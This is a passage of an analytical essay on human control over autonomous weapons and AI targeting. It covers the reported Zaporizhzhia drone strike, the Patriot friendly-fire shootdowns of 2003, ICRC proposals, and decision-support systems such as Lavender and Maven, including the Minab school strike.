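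It is less clear what was on board the drone that killed the three people. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си при удар* reports a camera and a minicomputer in that drone's wreckage, while Rzeczpospolita describes the Nvidia computers in the two unexploded drones. If investigators recovered the software only from other drones, they inferred this drone's behaviour from its similarity to them. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up.

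Even if the account is right, people might have picked the target. If the drone could attack only that station, and the software chose only which part of it to hit, the drone resembles a missile that adjusts its point of impact on a chosen building. If it would have attacked any propane tank it saw when it arrived, the operators had picked a class of target and a place to look. It would help to know whether the drone would have attacked another tank across the street. The reported training on types of object suggests that the operators picked a class, but it doesn't show whether the software also confined the drone to the station.

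The strict version would not necessarily have saved the victims. An operator could have complied with it by picking the propane tanks on a screen, and the drone could still have hit the wall. The rule about picking targets also doesn't determine whether the station was a lawful target.

### The claim about drones without a link

New Scientist published a different claim on 10 June 2026. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry who heads the drone maker Aero Center, told the magazine about a test two years earlier. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the test used fully autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area. *Украински AI*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that the test involved ten quadcopters sent to the front near Bakhmut.

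According to Tom's Hardware, Kokhanovskyy said the operators had no connection to the drones and no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed". This would break the strict version. The people behind the test set an area but apparently didn't choose a class of target either, so the drones would have attacked a wounded soldier or a farmer if they had seen one.

The evidence that the drones killed anyone is much weaker than the evidence from Zaporizhzhia. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that human-piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The claim that the autonomous drones killed them is based on that sighting. But soldiers near Bakhmut could have died from many other causes, and without video of the attack there was little evidence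 to rule those out. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, also treats the claim as unconfirmed.

Kokhanovskyy presumably knows what his company tested, but he also has an interest in how people see it. Actualno reports that Ukraine's rules currently bar fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that Kokhanovskyy thinks they should change. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that for now needs a person only at the last stage. InternetUA reports that a Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the key decisions. His statement is consistent with the story of a single test, but it suggests that such attacks were not his unit's normal practice.

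### What the rule costs under jamming

Jamming is the strongest military argument against the strict version. A small attack drone usually sends video to its pilot, and if the enemy jams the signal before the pilot has found a target, nobody can pick one. A force that follows the rule must then waste the drone or bring it home, which gives its enemy a reason to jam more.

Software can help drones hit far more often without choosing the target. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a CSIS report on *last-mile navigation*, in which software flies the drone over the last stretch. Hit rates rose from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent because the drone no longer needed a stable link or a very skilled pilot. Crews often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. One company's module costs $50 to $100.

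The pilot can pick the vehicle before the link fails, and the software can finish the attack. The CSIS report draws much of its material from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, so its figures are less reliable than those from a controlled trial, and manufacturers have reason to overstate the gain. But even if the true gain were half as large, it would be a major benefit, and armed forces could have it while still requiring a person to pick each target.

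Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar division of work for new interceptor drones. According to Outlook India, the operator selects an incoming Shahed-type drone and gives the order to attack. The interceptor can then guide itself and engage the target. Both armies also control some drones through fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot disrupt, but the cable limits where the drone can go.

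The remaining drawback is that some drones lose contact before anyone picks a target for them. Suppose a force launches 100 drones, and jamming cuts off 40 of them before that point. If the other 60 hit their picked targets 75 percent of the time, they make 45 hits. Under the strict version, the 40 attack nothing. If those 40 could search for targets themselves, hit 75 percent of what they chose, and chose correctly four times out of five, they would hit 24 more military targets and six things that are not military targets.

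The figures for the 40 drones are invented, and four correct strikes in five may be too generous. But they show why armed forces might resist the rule, since 24 extra hits would increase their successful strikes by about half. The six errors might hit burnt-out wrecks on an empty battlefield, or family cars on a road out of a town. A commander whose soldiers are about to lose their position may think the strict version of the rule gives up too many hits if the errors would only hit wrecks, but that is much harder to argue if they would hit family cars.

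Ukraine's reported rules suggest that even a country fighting under heavy jamming can require a person's involvement at the final stage. They do not show how much this reduces military effectiveness, or whether every unit obeys. Ukraine may have kept people involved partly because the software was not good enough. The CSIS report found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield, which is hard to reconcile with Kokhanovskyy's account unless the test was isolated. If search software becomes more reliable, the military case for exceptions will grow stronger.

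### A default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini would have a person choose each target by default. States could agree on exceptions, writing each as an "if-then" rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini think human control should act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, make somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

The "if" part would describe the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it behaves, and the "then" part would state the kind of human control required. For example, if a weapon attacks military objectives that people identified and mapped in advance, software could select the target as long as a person approved it before the attack. The same could apply to targets that appear at short notice, if a person has confirmed that no civilians or civilian objects are present. If a weapon such as Phalanx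 defends a ship or base with people in it, a person might only supervise and keep a veto. Loitering over an area, learning from data and operating in swarms would all be reasons for stricter control, because they can make a weapon less predictable.

The exception for targets mapped in advance can be consistent with the strict version. Amoroso and Tamburrini justify it by saying that people have already made the targeting decisions at the planning stage. If those people picked each bunker and the weapon only has to find the right one, it satisfies the strict version without another approval, but not if they mapped only an area where bunkers were likely. An international agreement would need to specify which of these cases the exception covers.

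The other exceptions do not account for jamming, which can cut a supervisor's contact with a weapon and leave it unsupervised. Since Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out full autonomy, the weapon should then stop attacking. But a defensive gun that stops whenever somebody jams its link would be of little use against a missile attack, so states would probably demand another exception. They would have less reason to if the supervisor sat beside the gun and controlled it by cable.

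The proposal is meant to make a treaty easier to accept, and it could do so because states would not have to give up their missile defences. It could also produce a long list of exceptions, especially if every army facing jamming asked for one. The requirement for international agreement guards against this, but negotiations would be slow. A state at war is unlikely to wait for them to finish if it believes that searching weapons will save its soldiers.

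These rules would forbid the drones in Kokhanovskyy's account. They would probably also forbid the Zaporizhzhia drone, if the reports are right, because software selected an object and nobody could approve or stop the attack. Its operators could answer that they had mapped the gas station in advance. To judge that defence, an investigator would need to know whether they had picked the tanks, the station or only the area, which is not yet clear from the public evidence.

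## Weapons sent to find a chosen class of target

The strict version of the principle forbids an officer from sending a weapon into a valley to search for launchers. Under a looser version, she has still chosen a class of target, and how much that choice matters depends on how narrowly she limits what the weapon could hit.

### Choosing through limits

In 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a scheme for keeping such weapons under human control. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, summarises it in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. Some of the controls apply to the weapon itself, such as limits on the type of target, the area and the time, and a way to switch it off. Others apply to its surroundings, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it is active. The rest let a person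 supervise the weapon and step in.

The limits on area and duration determine which objects the weapon will compare with its target profile. A limit on the number of strikes caps the damage if the profile or the intelligence is wrong. If there are no civilians in the area, a wrong match is less likely to kill someone who should have been safe.

Armed forces already mostly use autonomous weapons within limits like these. According to the ICRC, the usual targets are missiles, radars and warships, in places with no civilians or with barriers that keep them out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Landmines are the main exception. The ICRC worries that this restraint is weakening as armed forces invest in swarms and loitering munitions for offensive use.

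### How the area does part of the choosing

The earlier example of launchers and farm trucks showed that the same software can be reliable in one valley and unreliable in another. The officer can therefore affect how reliable a weapon is by choosing where to send it. To use another set of invented figures, suppose a weapon detects 95% of launchers and wrongly matches 1% of other vehicles. If she sends it over a district with 200 vehicles, four of which are launchers, it matches on average 3.8 launchers (95% of 4) and 1.96 other vehicles (1% of 196), so about 34% of its matches are wrong. If all four launchers are in one valley with 16 other vehicles, and she sends the weapon only there, it still matches 3.8 launchers on average but only 0.16 other vehicles, so about 4% of its matches are wrong.

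The software performs the same in both places. A match multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 95, which is the detection rate divided by the false-match rate. In the district, those odds start at 1 to 49, and a match raises them to 95 to 49. In the valley, they start at 1 to 4, and a match raises them to 95 to 4. By choosing the valley, the officer improved the odds after a match as much as engineers would by cutting the false-match rate about twelvefold, from 1% to about 0.08%, and searching the whole district.

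| Search | Launchers | Other vehicles checked | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district, one pass | 4 | 196 | 3.8 | 1.96 | 34% |
| Valley, one pass | 4 | 16 | 3.8 | 0.16 | 4% |
| A tenth of the district, picked at random | 0.4 | 19.6 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 34% |
| Valley for 40 minutes | 4 | 36 | 3.8 | 0.36 | 9% |
| Valley for 6 hours | 4 | 196 | 3.8 | 1.96 | 34% |

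The third row shows that choosing a smaller area doesn't by itself make each strike less likely to be a mistake. If the officer picks a tenth of the district at random, she leaves out launchers and other vehicles in the same proportion. The weapon makes fewer mistakes in total because it makes fewer strikes. The valley is a better choice only because she had reason to think the launchers were there.

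The last two rows assume that 30 other vehicles drive into the valley every hour and that the weapon checks each of them once. After six hours, it has checked as many other vehicles as there are in the whole district, so the officer has lost the benefit of choosing a small area. A real search could go worse, because if the weapon destroys all the launchers in the first hour, every later match is a mistake.

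Limiting the number of strikes helps with that problem. An officer who expects four launchers can allow only four strikes. But the limit does not make each strike more accurate. A weapon allowed only one strike in the district still has about a one in three chance of hitting the wrong vehicle.

The 1% is also an average, and the local mix of vehicles may be very different from the mix engineers tested. Some anti-tank weapons search for particular sounds or ground vibrations. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that construction and farm machinery can set them off. If three of the 16 other vehicles in the valley are combine harvesters that the weapon always mistakes for launchers, close to half of its matches will be wrong.

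The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it, or when they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. Wood thinks such an attack could still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is vital, no more discriminate weapon is available and the risk to civilians doesn't outweigh the military advantage. In the example, the chance of at least one wrong match is 86% in the district and 15% in the valley. If the other vehicles are civilian, the ICRC's test clearly rules out the search in the district. The test includes no figure that would settle the valley case, but the ICRC's separate limit on the presence of civilians would rule out both searches.

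### When there are only seconds to act

Even Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want a person to pick each target by default, would make an exception for guns such as Phalanx that defend ships against missiles. A ship's crew may have very little time to react. The curve of the Earth hides a missile flying 5 metres above the water from a radar at a height of 20 metres until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, it arrives about a minute and a half later. At 900 metres a second, it takes about half a minute.

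The crew can use that time to check for friendly aircraft and switch the gun to automatic. But a gun of this kind can hit a missile only at close range. If its range is two kilometres, the slower missile crosses it in under seven seconds and the faster one in just over two. A sailor who needs five seconds to read the display, decide and press a button would leave the gun less than two seconds to stop the slower missile and no time to stop the faster one. If four missiles arrived together, the sailor would need 20 seconds to respond to them all.

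So the crew chooses the class of target in advance, by switching the gun on and setting the speeds and headings that count as a threat. This seems reasonable, since few things fly straight at a warship just above the waves at the speed of sound. Wood goes further and says missile defences attack objects that "can, by definition, only be hostile". That is true of enemy missiles, but the weapon responds to a radar track that looks like a missile's, and the track may belong to something else.

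### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system made this mistake twice during the invasion of Iraq. It was deployed to stop ballistic missiles, and its crews could also defend themselves against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radars. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended and stopped at least eight. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

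According to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army, accepts that defence against ballistic missiles is too fast and complex for a person to control every step. But he had warned the Army for years about relying on automatic mode, because it gave operators very few chances to influence what the system did.

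On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The computer's criteria for these missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to the threat from Iraq.

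Other checks failed too. The Tornado's transponder should have identified it as friendly but did not reply, probably because its power supply had failed. The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification system. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about other aircraft nearby. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system rather than look for false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

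US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but found the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft. By both accounts, much of the error occurred before the crew detected anything, when other people decided what would count as a missile.

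After this, Hawley writes, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. In April, electromagnetic interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare for an attack, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

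An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. His earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), says that tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but that crew training and procedures never accounted for this. The board itself called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

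The Patriot record is a real case similar to the invented valley. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and American Patriot units shot down two of them, or one for every 20,500 flights. That rate is about 200 times lower than the 1% in the example. But those two aircraft accounted for 18% of the units' 11 engagements, because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles. Sorties are a crude measure, since one flight could pass several batteries or none. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot units might have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

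The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended more control for operators. It also criticised the encrypted identification system, which had performed poorly in exercises for years without anyone fixing it. Both points make sense, but fixing the identification system might have saved the Tornado without any change in the operators' role. The crew launched the missile at a track that the computer had classified, which is closer to approving a proposed target than to sending a weapon to search by itself.

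It is unclear how much automation was to blame in more recent cases. In December 2024, a US cruiser shot down a Navy Super Hornet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic. In March 2026, Kuwait shot down three American F-15s. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a few days later that many people suspected a Patriot, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. If the sources were right, a pilot may have made the same kind of mistake.

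### Hold, tight and free

Air defence forces already have a standard way to delegate the choice of targets. In US and NATO practice, a commander gives crews one of three *weapons control orders*.

| Order | When a crew may fire | An aircraft that nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | The crew leaves it alone unless it seems to be attacking them |
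| Weapons tight | Only at aircraft that the crew has positively identified as hostile | The crew leaves it alone, with the same exception |
| Weapons free | At any aircraft that the crew has not positively identified as friendly | The crew may shoot it down |

Suppose there are 40 aircraft in a crew's sector. Two are hostile, but the crew can positively identify only one of them. The other 38 are friendly, but one has a broken transponder. Under weapons tight, the crew may fire only at the identified hostile aircraft, so the other gets through. Under weapons free, the crew may fire at both hostile aircraft and also at the friendly one with the broken transponder. When a commander chooses between these orders, she chooses which mistake to risk without knowing which aircraft will appear. She can give different orders for different areas and altitudes, and change them by radio.

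An officer who sends out a searching weapon makes a similar decision when she sets how closely an object must match the profile. Supporters of such weapons could reasonably ask why armies may delegate the choice of target to a 20-year-old at a radar screen but not to software. The main difference is that an operator under weapons tight still judges each aircraft after the order is given and can hold fire because something seems odd. A weapon only applies its threshold, and it can't receive a new order if it has lost its link. Weapons free would also be a poor model for a weapon on the ground, where the law presumes, in case of doubt, that a person or a normally civilian object is protected.

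The Patriot cases show two ways such orders can fail. All three orders allow self-defence, so even weapons hold would not have protected the Tornado from a crew who believed a missile was coming at them. In the F/A-18 case, the standby setting had worked as an improvised weapons hold until the officer lifted it by accident, because in automatic mode the order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire. A searching weapon would need separate commands for getting ready and for firing, and a clear display of what it may currently attack.

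### The ICRC's proposed bans and limits

The ICRC has asked states for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons and set limits on all others, because it doesn't want to leave such settings to each army.

One ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". A user would have to know how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, how the weapon might fail and how an enemy might fool it. The ICRC is concerned about weapons that keep learning after launch and about swarms whose members behave together in ways nobody planned.

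It isn't clear how much this would ban. In its legal analysis, the ICRC objects mainly to machine learning that changes a weapon's behaviour after activation. But its proposed rules describe weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, without that qualification. This could include any weapon with trained image recognition, even one that doesn't change after testing. Wood thinks a weapon should be judged by whether it is predictable enough for a particular mission. The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects, so if its objection is only to weapons that change after activation, its position is fairly close to Wood's.

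The other ban would cover weapons that anyone designs or uses to target people directly. For the rest, the ICRC wants these limits:

- The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- The user must limit the area, the duration and the scale of the operation, including the number of strikes.
- The user may activate the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
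- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it. Otherwise it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

Under these rules, the officer could not send her weapon into the valley if farmers were there, however good its software was. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would also be a considerable military disadvantage. Wood says that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and take soldiers into assaults. The ICRC's limit would bar autonomous weapons from attacking any of these vehicles, including those carrying assault troops, though a van's shape doesn't show whether it is carrying ammunition or wounded soldiers.

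States have written limits of this kind into treaties before. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. Landmines are a less encouraging precedent. In 1980 and 1996, states agreed on restrictions and precautions, which came to include fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states then decided these weren't enough for mines that a person sets off, and agreed to ban them in 1997. No such ban exists for mines meant for vehicles. A weapon that searches for forty minutes is much less dangerous to civilians than a mine that waits for years, so the failure of limits on mines doesn't show that limits on these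 weapons would fail.

### Wood's case against a general ban

Wood thinks the rule of distinction restricts what people attack, and that many critics misunderstand it when they argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. He notes that a bomb can't tell them apart at all. People may not use a weapon where its weaknesses would lead to an unlawful attack, but they may use it elsewhere. A weapon that confuses excavators with tanks could be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful beside a building site. Wood accepts that the law forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, but he thinks users can direct most autonomous weapons well enough. He also accepts that a weapon without limits on time and place could be a grave danger over a large area.

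Wood illustrates the argument with an enemy command centre next to an office building in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work in the centre, which is so important that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker could drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very well and weapons less well. The drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm would require the attacker to use the drone.

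The comparison is uncomfortable for anyone who would prefer the bomb, but it relies on Wood's claim that the command centre is the target in both cases. The bomb destroys the building and kills the people in it, whereas the drone leaves the building standing and shoots people one at a time. It shoots a cleaner because he is holding a mop. If a commander ordered soldiers to go in and shoot anyone holding a long object, knowing that this would include the cleaners, it would be hard to call the cleaners' deaths incidental.

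Wood replies that neither the drone nor the commander has broken the rule. The drone isn't an agent and only executes a process, and the commander was aiming at the command centre. The ICRC, which counts each strike as an attack by whoever activated the weapon, would hold the commander responsible. The two sides disagree about whether the commander has launched one attack on a building or several attacks on people. On Wood's account, fewer civilians die in this case, but an attacker could also name any important building as the target and treat every misidentified person inside as collateral damage, as long as the total was not excessive.

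### Why profiles fail most with people

Target profiles rely on proxies for whether something is a lawful target. These proxies work well for radars and, in most places, for launchers. The proxies for people, such as clothing, posture and objects they are holding, are much weaker because a person's status depends partly on their intentions and can change in seconds.

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them, he keeps his protection from attack. If he is stealing them to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers may attack him while he does so. A camera would record the same movements in both cases, so more footage wouldn't help to tell them apart.

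Surrender raises a similar problem. Wood points out that the law protects soldiers who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, so an attacker doesn't have to guess at unexpressed intentions. He thinks machines can recognise gestures such as laying down a weapon and raising both hands, and reports that some existing systems already can. The ICRC replies that there is no single agreed sign. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it only as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may also look much like one about to raise it. Wood is probably right that machines can recognise standard gestures, but frightened or injured people may not make them.

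Wounded soldiers are an even harder case, because the weapon's own attack can create the error. If its first strike leaves soldiers unable to defend themselves, the law protects them from then on, but they still wear the uniforms the weapon is set to detect. A burnt-out launcher might also still match the target profile, but hitting it again would only waste a missile. The ICRC warns that using such weapons against people in swarms, or otherwise on a large scale, could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law forbids.

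Wood answers that attackers are legally judged by the information reasonably available to them. Soldiers clearing a trench can see and hear that a man is helpless, but the pilot of a fast jet often can't, so the law requires less of the pilot. In the same way, a weapon with poor sensors might lawfully attack people whom a nearby soldier would have to spare. This argument has a limit, because the commander also chooses the weapon. On the ICRC's view of precautions, a commander who had infantry or a better drone available can't justify killing helpless soldiers by citing the poor camera on the weapon she sent.

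In wars against fighters without uniforms, Wood would have the weapon attack only people who use arms in a way that makes them lawful targets, such as by aiming at friendly soldiers. He concedes that this would miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by phone. Such a narrow profile would prevent many mistakes, but it would also let much of the enemy escape, so an army might be tempted to widen it. A wider profile could match more civilians than fighters. If a town of 500 people contains five fighters, and the weapon detects 95% of fighters and wrongly matches 1% of everyone else, it will on average match 4.75 fighters and 4.95 civilians.

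These difficulties don't make every possible attack on people by an autonomous weapon illegal. The ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such attacks would not carry a significant risk of violations. Wood therefore seems right that the rule of distinction doesn't ban them outright. But the ICRC is asking states to agree on a new ban, and states have banned weapons that had some lawful uses. A soldier could lay an anti-personnel mine in a fenced field where no civilian ever goes, and most states banned those mines anyway because of what they did in practice.

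The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people therefore depends on how armed forces would use them. If attackers followed Wood's reasoning carefully, a ban would risk more civilian deaths. In his example, an attacker who could not use the drone might drop the bomb, killing up to seven more civilians. But a ban would save lives if armies would otherwise send these weapons to search towns for long periods using loose target profiles. There is little evidence about which kind of use would be more common, because armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons almost entirely against objects.

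## Targets proposed by software and approved by people

Under the third version of the principle, software finds and proposes a target, and the force attacks only if a person approves. This could prevent some of the mistakes a searching weapon would make. For example, a person could see that the man with the mop was a cleaner, if she had time to look and the picture was good enough to show the mop.

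The software that proposes targets is a decision-support system. It usually runs at a headquarters, which, as Sari notes, has far more processing capacity than a weapon can carry. The software can therefore compare a truck with months of records as well as with a stored shape. But the person who reviews the proposal may have only those same records to judge it by.

### How software arrives at a proposal

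Palantir's Maven Smart System starts by *fusing* data from sources such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. US Central Command's version took in 179 sources of data in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Fusing includes working out which records refer to the same thing, and mistakes at this stage can be hard to notice later. If a camera detects a farmer's truck and a receiver picks up a suspect's phone 50 metres away, software might link the two and wrongly attribute the suspect's call history to the farmer.

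Software then matches what the sensors detect with types of object it has learned to recognise. Maven puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video.

A system may also *score* each candidate by combining the evidence about it. Armed forces publish little about how they do this, but an invented example shows one risk. Suppose the odds that a certain kind of building is a command post are 1 to 100, and three reports about one such building each multiply those odds by ten. If the reports are independent, they raise the odds to 10 to 1, or about 91%. If all three repeat the same old database entry, they count as one report and the odds are only 1 to 10, or about 9%, but software that treats them as independent would still give the building a score of 91%.

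Someone must also set a *threshold*, the score at which a candidate becomes a proposal. In another invented example, a district has 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers, and staff have 40 hours in total to review the software's proposals.

| Threshold | Launchers proposed | Other vehicles proposed | Share of proposals that are wrong | Review time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 20 | 25% | 30 minutes |
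| Medium | 80 | 120 | 60% | 12 minutes |
| Low | 90 | 910 | 91% | 2.4 minutes |

If a commander lowers the threshold, the software finds more launchers, but each proposal is less trustworthy. Unless the commander also adds staff, there is less time to check each one. Both effects lead to more mistaken strikes.

Software can also rank the proposed targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and order them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

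The reviewer sees the software's output, which may be a box on a video, a label and a place on a list. She doesn't see the candidates that fell below the threshold. Unless the designers have chosen to show her, she also doesn't see how old the records are, whether they come from the same source, or whether another system holds evidence against the proposal.

### Habsora and Lavender

Public argument about approval has centred on two decision-support systems that Israel used in Gaza. Habsora, also called the Gospel, mainly proposes buildings, and Lavender deals with people. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an account of Lavender from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that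 the target was male. The army had reportedly adopted Lavender's lists after a sample check suggested that the system was right about 90% of the time.

If that rate held for everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that the target is male would reveal the mistake when a woman was using a militant's phone, but not when a male civilian shared a militant's name, however long the reviewer spent on the check.

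The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence commanders required in a target.

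Outsiders can't settle this without records of how long each review took and how many proposals the officers refused. But the explanation that Kahn and her colleagues prefer is not very reassuring either. If commanders accept a low level of confidence, a reviewer can follow the rules carefully and still approve as targets many people who are not militants, in which case the person who set the standard did much of the choosing.

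### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. The pace then fell to an average of about 340 targets a day over the first 38 days, based on the White House's count of more than 13,000. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

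The number of people who reviewed these targets is not public. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with Maven and about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. If 20 people had to review 1,000 proposals in 24 hours, without sleeping or doing anything else, each person would have 50 proposals and about 29 minutes for each. One person working alone under the same conditions would have 86 seconds per proposal.

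| Reviewers | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 400 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person, without a break | 86 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 people, without a break | 29 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 20 people, each on a 12-hour shift | 14 minutes | 36 minutes |
| The same 20, with two people checking each target | 7 minutes | 18 minutes |

Fourteen minutes might be enough to confirm that a radar is still standing on a hilltop, but it is not much time to work out who uses a two-storey building, how many civilians are nearby and whether a smaller weapon would do. It is still far more than the 45 seconds per target in the account that Schwarz and Renic cite.

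The table is only a guide to the Iran campaign, because planners prepared many of the first day's targets before it began. According to a column in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, Palantir's chief technology officer said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026. With eight-hour days and five-day weeks, the 2003 figure comes to between 52 and 104 hours of work per target. Two weeks of 12-hour days would be about 10 minutes per target. He was promoting his company's product, and his figures don't measure how many of the targets were right. But if the claim is even roughly true, analysts might have noticed mistakes in some of the time that Maven saved.

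### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of the Pentagon's inquiry is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials who took part in the inquiry.

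The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls separated it from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still classified the site as military when staff entered it into Maven with other possible targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because images from that time should have shown the painted walls and pitch.

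The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Klare notes that officials had told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and had blamed human error. These accounts are compatible, because Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it while the people using it skipped a check they thought the software had done.

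Staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm might also have caught the mistake. According to the officials, the Pentagon had cut such teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. If the one remaining person had tried to review 1,000 targets in a day, she would have had 86 seconds for each target, as the table shows. The original ten, dividing the work, would have had about 14 minutes per target. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

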